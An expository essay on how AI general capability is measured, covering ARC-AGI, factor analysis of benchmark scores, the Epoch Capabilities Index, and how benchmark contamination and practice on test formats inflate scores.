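The formula also can't be computed, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every possible output. Writing a short solution to a task gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Since the formula divides one such length by another, upper limits on both don't determine the ratio. Chollet hoped for computable approximations and admitted that his test doesn't measure the generalization difficulty of its tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation used a rough substitute to check that its games were different enough.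 Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

So an ARC score is not a value of $I$. The definition can still rank some learners without any calculation. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and one started with less relevant knowledge and needed less training, that one learned more efficiently. This comparison can't rank pairs like Models A and B, where one has more priors and the other needs more experience. Pairs of real language models are nearly always like that, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much of a solution was in the pretraining data.

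The best-supported objection is that developers can train models on the test format. A program can check answers to ARC puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass, repeating this millions of times. The model then needs to learn much less during the test itself. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours ARC uses for numbers, although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows convincingly that ARC material was in the training data, but not how much it raised the model's score.

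A result from the 2026 competition is more informative, at least about ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is above the previous year's winning score, though on a different set of tasks, and the model had about a fiftieth of that winner's parameters. Such a small network is unlikely to have much general capability. If it doesn't, then a narrow system can achieve a fair score on these puzzles, which is the point Chollet made about chess.

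The foundation tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for by releasing only 25 of its 135 games and deliberately making the private ones different and more difficult. This should make good scores on the private games more meaningful. A model could still have practiced on a large scale with artificial games of the same general type, and counting its actions wouldn't reveal this, because the count measures only experience during the test.

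Even if a system scored well on ARC without any practice, it would be unclear what that score predicts. In 2019 Chollet speculated that a system that could solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but he said this might be completely wrong. Testing this would require comparing models' ARC scores with how quickly they learn ordinary work, such as a company's accounting procedures.

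### Skills supplied as text

A person can also give a model a new skill through the prompt, without changing its parameters. The simplest method is to include worked examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic with and without examples. It got 34% of three-digit additions right without examples and 80% with them. On two-digit multiplication, the kind of step the pencil question needs, its score rose only from 20% to 29%. The examples evidently helped much more where the model could already partly do the sums.

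An improvement like this may not mean that the model learned anything from the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and most models' scores on classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. The scores depended more on whether the examples showed the format, the possible answers and the sort of text to expect. In those tasks the examples mainly elicited skills the models already had. In ARC, as with examples in a secret code, the examples are the model's only source for the rule. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by corrupting the examples and checking how far the scores fall.

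For longer jobs, developers now write skill files. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, describe the usual contents: a name, a short description, instructions for a type of task and sometimes scripts or reference material. The model first sees only the names and descriptions, and the software loads the full text of the files that look relevant. (The word is confusing here. A skill file is a set of instructions, and whether a model that reads it has the skill is a separate matter.)

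*SkillsBench* (2026), the most direct controlled comparison, tested the same agents on more than 80 tasks under three conditions: without skill files, with carefully prepared ones, and with files that the model wrote for itself before starting. The prepared files raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points. The gain was around 50 points in healthcare and under five in software engineering, perhaps because models already know most of what a programming file would contain. The prepared files made results worse on 16 tasks. The files that models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average, possibly because a model can't write down a procedure it doesn't know.

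Models do better at writing their own instructions when they can try things out first. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built around an open model, that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games in short bursts of actions. The system records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the earlier text no longer fits in the prompt. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without changing any of its parameters in response to the test games. Frieder also used reinforcement learning to prepare the model in one of the submissions, and attributes the results to a combination of many design choices, so the files alone don't explain them.

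In Chollet's terms, a skill file written by a person is another way to "buy" a skill. It raises the score by adding to what the system knows at the start, and deleting the file removes the benefit. But models differ in how much they can do with the same file, and that difference is a property of the models. Luo and colleagues compared several methods of finding the right file and found that only part of the improvement in finding files carried over to task results. Having the right instructions in the prompt was often not enough, because the model still had to apply them correctly.

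## General capability as a common factor in test scores

Chollet argued that one high score is weak evidence of general capability, because developers can engineer or train a system to do well at almost any single task. A pattern across many tests might be better evidence. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at coding and history, one underlying ability may explain all three results. The British psychologist Charles Spearman made this inference about people in 1904, after noticing that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He later called this common ability *g*. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have applied methods derived from his work to language models. They almost always find strong correlations between test scores, but they disagree about how many abilities lie behind them, and such correlations can arise without any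 common ability.

### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose five models take three tests and get these invented scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 70 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Here it is 0.8 between mathematics and coding, 0.8 between mathematics and history, and 0.7 between coding and history.

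With principal component analysis (PCA), a researcher puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. For these scores the weights are 0.59 for mathematics and 0.57 for each of the other tests. This sum, called the first component, accounts for 84% of the total variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Here it is coding minus history, which accounts for 10% of the variance. It separates Model D, which is much better at coding than at history, from Models C and E, which are slightly better at history.

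Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor, the standardized score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

$$z_{mb} = \lambda_b\, g_m + \varepsilon_{mb}.$$

Here $g_m$ is the model's level on the common factor, $\lambda_b$ is the loading, or how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is whatever is peculiar to the test, including luck. If the assumption is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for mathematics and 0.84 for the other two reproduce all three correlations. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, which averages 77% here. PCA gave a higher figure because it mixes what the tests share with what is peculiar to each, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains.

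The perfect fit is no evidence for a common factor, because three loadings were adjusted to match only three correlations. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so a one-factor model can fail to fit. If one factor accounts for all six correlations, they must satisfy conditions such as $r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24}$. Spearman took this kind of pattern as the sign of a general ability.

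Both methods describe differences between models. If all five models matched each other on every task, neither method would find a factor, however general the models' abilities were. A factor that accounts for 77% of the differences between models also doesn't imply that a single mechanism produces 77% of what happens inside any one of them.

### One factor, three or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that three factors described the data best and interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text) and reasoning. The three accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually look for at least 0.95, which is unsurprising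 with so few models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced a similar grouping.

Their most useful result on general capability is that models that had been through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on language modelling (−0.50). It makes sense that training a model to answer questions would make it worse at predicting ordinary web text. But if a developer can raise one factor while lowering another, the scores reflect more than a single general capability.

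A much larger sample pointed to one dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge, but found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning how much the models have already learned. In Chollet's terms, a high score on it could come from efficient learning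 or from a lot of training.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger factor in newer results. Across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

By contrast, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They call these factors skills, and they include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. A model's score on a factor is a statistical measure, so it doesn't establish that the model reliably succeeds at any particular kind of task.

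The totals differ partly because the researchers used different rules for when to stop adding factors. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors larger than those that appear in random data, which left one. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that accounted for more variance than one average test, and wanted the factors together to account for 85% of the variance. A dominant factor covering 75% would not have been enough by itself. They don't claim that their total of eight is the only correct one.

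Researchers can also often describe the same correlations between scores with either one broad factor and several narrow ones, or several factors of middling breadth. Maimon and colleagues required their eight skills to be uncorrelated, so a general factor could not appear as a correlation between them. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and comprehension and reasoning did so at 0.51, so a broader factor could underlie both. The studies therefore conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. They all found that a few dimensions capture most of the differences between models, but they can't establish what produces those dimensions.

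### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, but this rarely happens. Old models never took the new tests, and developers stop running old tests once nearly every model gets full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organization Epoch AI, handles the missing results by estimating model capability and benchmark difficulty together. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 allow them to be compared on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as the index's inputs.

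Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%.

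The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. The fitting uses only benchmark scores, so a model doesn't score higher just for being new or large.

For the original version, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. This method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive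 to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how Epoch AI adjusts these scores.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra now have the top scores, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) described Google as closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

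A high ranking doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong tested six models, including the two highest-ranked, on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The index can't be evidence that general capability is one thing, because its formula assumes that it is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. How well the number predicts individual scores is more informative. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. That is a good result for such a simple formula, though it slightly overstates how well the formula predicts, because the same scores were used to fit it.

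Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

### "Claudiness" and two explanations of the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the same split from a PCA of the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest ranged from only 0.19 to 0.30, so it was close to a plain average of the benchmarks. The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers or carry out office work, and negative weights to two visual tests and some very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from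 OpenAI.

The second component was only borderline statistically significant. The analysis also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are. But newer results show similar specialization. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reached the result in its title by comparing models' scores in those subjects with their general scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, when its general score was 166. The six-point gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. That is large enough to matter to someone choosing a model, but much smaller than the difference between this model and one from 2024.

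Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which raises every score. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of this work because their customers want models that are good at many things, so the scores still rise together.

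The choice between them matters for forecasts. In the deep world, a breakthrough in mathematics should bring gains in areas that nobody worked on. In the contingent world, developers must pay for each improvement separately, so broad progress will continue only while they can afford to add training data for field after field.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries is similar evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such tasks if one ability determined performance on every task. But developers might buy them even if practice on them generalized well, because a task for accountants could be a good way to improve the common ability.

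Neither the deep account nor the contingent account seems right in its pure form. If the deep account were completely right, one company's models would not differ consistently from another's once we allowed for their general level, yet they seem to. The contingent account is hard to reconcile with the early history of language models. Epoch AI recalls that models trained only to predict loosely selected web text began to beat specialized systems on many language tasks, even though their developers had not worked on each task separately.

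### Correlations without a common ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman in 1916 with test scores he had generated by throwing dice. Each score was a sum of independent components, and different tests shared some of their components. The correlations between the tests had the pattern that Spearman took as the sign of a general ability, although Thomson had built no such ability into the scores.

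His idea works for the table of five models as well. Imagine that performance depends on 1,000 small abilities that have nothing to do with each other, so that being good at one makes a model no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a score is the sum of a model's levels on the abilities in that selection. Say the mathematics test uses 914 of them, and the coding and history tests use 700 each. Mathematics will share about 640 with each of the other tests, and coding and history will share about 490. If all the small abilities vary equally, the correlation between two tests is

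$$r_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\, n_j}},$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of abilities that the tests use and $n_{ij}$ is the number they share. This gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the same correlations as before. Factor analysis would again find a factor accounting for 77% of the variance. Adding more tests wouldn't expose the difference, because random selection produces correlations that are, on average, products of one number for each test, just as a common factor does.

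So a general factor doesn't require a general ability. The argument is sound, but high correlations make it a weaker objection to the deep account than it first appears. Each test would have to use about 73% of all the small abilities to produce the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. If nearly three quarters of a model's abilities contribute to its score on any test, the model has something close to a general capability for most practical purposes. The remaining difference is that a developer could improve some of those abilities without improving the rest.

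Thomson's picture also falls between Epoch AI's two worlds. Training that strengthens one small ability would raise scores on every test that uses it and on no others, so gains would carry over more between tests that share more abilities.

Language models' scores on different tests may also correlate for a reason that doesn't require the tests to overlap. Suppose that playing chess and translating Welsh are unrelated abilities, and that developers work on both every year. Each pair of numbers in this invented table is a model's chess score followed by its Welsh score.

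| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
| 2 | 35, 35 | 35, 45 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 |
| 3 | 55, 55 | 55, 65 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 |

Within any one year, the correlation between chess and Welsh scores is exactly zero. A model that is good at chess is equally likely to be good or bad at Welsh. Across all twelve models, however, the correlation is 0.91, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. These figures are high only because both scores rise by 20 points a year.

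Comparing models from the same year doesn't always let us determine whether a common ability contributed to their scores. If a real common ability had risen by the same amount in every model each year, and other things had caused the differences within each year, the table would look exactly the same. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the developers worked on chess and Welsh separately or found one improvement that raised both.

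### Date, size, ancestry and the choice of tests

A wide range of release dates can inflate the correlations between benchmarks. Among benchmarks that share enough models, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the figures for pairs within a subject and across subjects differ by only about 0.1. But one of its datasets includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer of those two higher. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate in the same way in a sample that included both toddlers and adults. This is one reason to be careful about comparing the common factor in language models with the weaker one in people, since researchers usually study people who are much closer in developmental age.

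Size has a similar effect. Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's parameter count correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and about 0.5 with each of the other two factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a proxy for model size. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn influence test scores, and which allows for measurement error. On a large set of leaderboard results, this statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on new tests more accurately than methods that estimate capabilities with PCA and then relate them to performance.

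This improves measurement, but it doesn't make general capability an illusion. Size is a cause of ability rather than an ability. A larger network might have more of one general capability, or it might have room for more unrelated facts and tricks, and removing the effect of size would remove the dominant factor in either case. Parameter count also doesn't seem to explain all the differences between models, since newer models often beat larger old ones. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, it correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so a linear relationship with size accounts for less than a third of the variance in that factor.

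Many models are also closely related. Of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed, nine came from OpenAI and eight from Cohere, and several differed mainly in size or fine-tuning. If one good base model has a hundred fine-tuned descendants that do well on everything, they count as a hundred observations in the statistics, although they are closer to one. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar scores or names and got much the same results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591. This suggests that near-copies had little effect on the results, but it is weaker evidence about shared ancestry, because two models built on the same base can have very different names.

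The choice of tests also affects the general factor. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. They accept that this may have inflated their general factor. Developers pay most attention to well-known benchmarks, so some of the correlation may reflect which companies prepare for all of them. The choice of models also matters. The ECI requires at least four usable benchmark scores, which excludes a system like AlphaGo that is superhuman at the board game Go but can't attempt anything else. Leaving out such specialists makes ability look more general than it is across all AI systems.

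### What would separate the explanations

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they can't have seen in training, and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. If they do, that favours the deep world, since no developer would have worked on the task. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the selection towards tests that don't fit the pattern.

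Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. Ten models' average scores on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, as the deep account would predict. But one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles about finding the missing piece of a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 when the puzzles were images. This is weak evidence of an exception, because with ten models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7 could plausibly produce this result. A model could also reason well but score badly because it misread the image.

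Epoch AI reports that Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scoring within a point of their general level. This would fit the contingent account well if Anthropic had started to train its models harder on mathematics. Otherwise, it would suggest that gains in other areas had spread to mathematics. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so we would need to know whether Anthropic changed its training.

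Comparing models of the same age, size and family would remove several of the confounds. A correlation that remained would be stronger evidence of a common ability than one from a sample that mixes GPT-2 with today's models. But the most direct approach is to intervene by training copies of one model on chess alone and then testing their Welsh. Welsh should improve along with chess if a common ability is responsible for both, and stay the same if the abilities are separate. On Thomson's account, it should improve only to the extent that the two tasks draw on the same small abilities.

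## When practice for a test raises the score

Developers know which benchmarks people will judge their models by, and preparing for those benchmarks can raise a model's scores without improving it more generally. In the simplest case, a test question gets into the training data and the model answers it from memory. A developer could also train the model on thousands of word problems similar to those on the test, which would make it better at word problems but not necessarily at anything else. Or the model may learn only the answer format, such as choosing a letter from A to D. Replacing the test questions with new ones exposes a model that has memorised the answers, but not one that has practised word problems, because it will do well on new word problems too.

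### Test questions in the training data

Researchers call it contamination when training data includes test material. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found signs of it in GPT-3 and several other models. After accounting for the datasets' difficulty, they found that the models did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones.

More recent models have memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, an important coding test made up of 500 problems from the history of open-source software. A model must write a fix for each problem without seeing the tests used to judge it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorised. All three reproduced details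 of some original fixes or problem descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

It is harder to tell how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced it. That knowledge would also help a working programmer, but here it got the model past a flaw in the test. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had similar hidden requirements, which favour a model that has seen the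 solution.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for memorised questions in four recent base models from Chinese companies. Base models tend to follow one question with another, so the experimenters let them keep writing. They counted a test question as leaked only if a model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, with none of this in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

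The experimenters then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This penalty seems too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The figures for GSM8K imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked questions right, but also about 87% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the figures are 99% and 97%. Either memorisation added only a few points, or ERNIE had also memorised many of the questions it didn't write out.

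A model can also pick up a test's marking rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench, where models carry out tasks on a computer's command line. On 9 of 63 tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests that it couldn't have got from the instructions or from anything on the computer. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. When asked to list its instructions for harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro included the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed for each of the four voices, though it could have learned these from music textbooks, which give standard ranges for choir voices. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence when they changed a task to contradict a hidden rule and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

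Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough to prevent contamination, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions of the questions may remain (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026). *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping a test private deals with only one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that those with private questions stopped separating the best models no later than those with public questions. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that scores rise.

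### New and altered questions

One way to check for memorisation is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a new set, GSM1k. Some model families did worse on the new questions, but the best models of the time did about as well as on GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) instead turned GSM8K questions into templates and changed the names and numbers. Models often did worse when only the numbers changed, which suggests that they depended partly on the familiar versions.

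*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. It generated new problems, removed parts that couldn't be worked out from the rest, and tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill them in. The models succeeded much less often than on existing benchmarks. This is good evidence that they had not memorised the new problems, but it doesn't measure how much memorisation had raised their scores on the old ones.

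MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

These drops may mean the models had adapted too closely to the original tasks. But the two models lost similar amounts, which we would also expect if the altered tasks were harder. A useful control would be a model that finished training before DeepSWE came out. If it also lost about 14 points, familiarity with the tasks couldn't explain its drop.

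### Giving every model the same practice

A researcher can give all the models the same further practice before testing them, instead of trying to find out how much each has already practised. In an invented example, three models take a test of word problems, train on the same 10,000 practice problems and take the test again.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 78 |
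| Newer model X | 70 | 79 |
| Newer model Y | 70 | 90 |

Both newer models start 20 points ahead of the older one. After practice on 10,000 problems, X's lead shrinks to one point, so nearly all of its original lead probably came from practice that the older model had missed. Y is still 12 points ahead, so it has some advantage that the older model couldn't gain from those problems, such as better pretraining.

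The comparison works only if the models get enough practice and the test is hard enough. After 500 problems, the older model might have reached 60 and X 72, which would make X look better than it is. If all three models scored 99 after practice, Y's lead would also disappear, but only because the test had no room left to show it.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, applied this method to 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, because around that time developers began to report adding instructions and question-answering material to pretraining. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they estimated the computing power that went into pretraining each one and fitted the formula

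$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing once $\log C$ passes $c_e$, and $\alpha$ is how fast it rises. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. $\theta$ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

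Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved far more than the newer ones. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On MMLU, the difference was still only half a point when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each newer model but not for the older ones, which suggests that the gap did not shrink just because the fine-tuning settings suited older models.

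To check that practice could produce a gap this large, the researchers took only the older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. This was a real experiment because the copies differed from the originals only in the practice. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly wider margins than the newer models had shown. Fine-tuning both groups on the same data reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

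Another experiment separated knowledge from answer format. In a multiple-choice evaluation, the model is given all the options and picks a letter. In a "cloze" evaluation, it is given only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The figures are the gaps between newer and older models, in percentage points.

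| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Newer models seem to have been better mainly at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had memorised the questions or knew more, they should also have done better in the cloze format.

Giving every model the same practice also changed comparisons between model families. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families had similar scores for their compute. Practice also lowered the compute at which models began to beat guessing on MMLU. Without practice, older models needed roughly the compute of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version, but after 64,000 practice examples they needed only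 about that of the 410-million-parameter version.

These results don't mean that AI had stopped improving, because the study compares models with equal pretraining compute, and models with more compute still did better after practice. Newer models may also have some real advantage. In a separate analysis, their estimated advantage on GSM8K that didn't come from practice was zero, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true advantage of five or six points.

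### Equal practice for reasoning models

Those 56 models are all from 2024 or earlier, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared base models with versions that had gone through SFT or RLVR for mathematics. They first found that one small model's score on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on the source of the 1,000 examples used to fine-tune it.

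Researchers let the models practise on the test questions, almost entirely without the answers. Each model first went through reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. For the remaining questions, it produced many answers to each, and the training rewarded the most common one. Before this practice, the reported scores of the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average about 27 points above the base model's. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared. Practising on half of the questions raised scores about as much on the other half, so the models weren't just adapting to particular questions.

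Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the practice was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which could have closed the gap by improving the base model's reasoning. Still, the base model caught up even though it received almost no outside information about which answers were correct, which suggests that it could already find many of them. Models trained on the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead after practice, so their advantage must have been more than familiarity with the format.

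### Practice as a source of general capability

A developer might reply that models become generally capable by practising many kinds of tasks, so subtracting the effect of practice from a model's score would understate its general capability. People also become good at reasoning partly by doing exercises. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares pretraining documents with benchmark questions and favours similar ones. If the benchmarks are varied enough, it is hard to tell whether a developer using this method is preparing the model for tests or choosing data that builds general capability.

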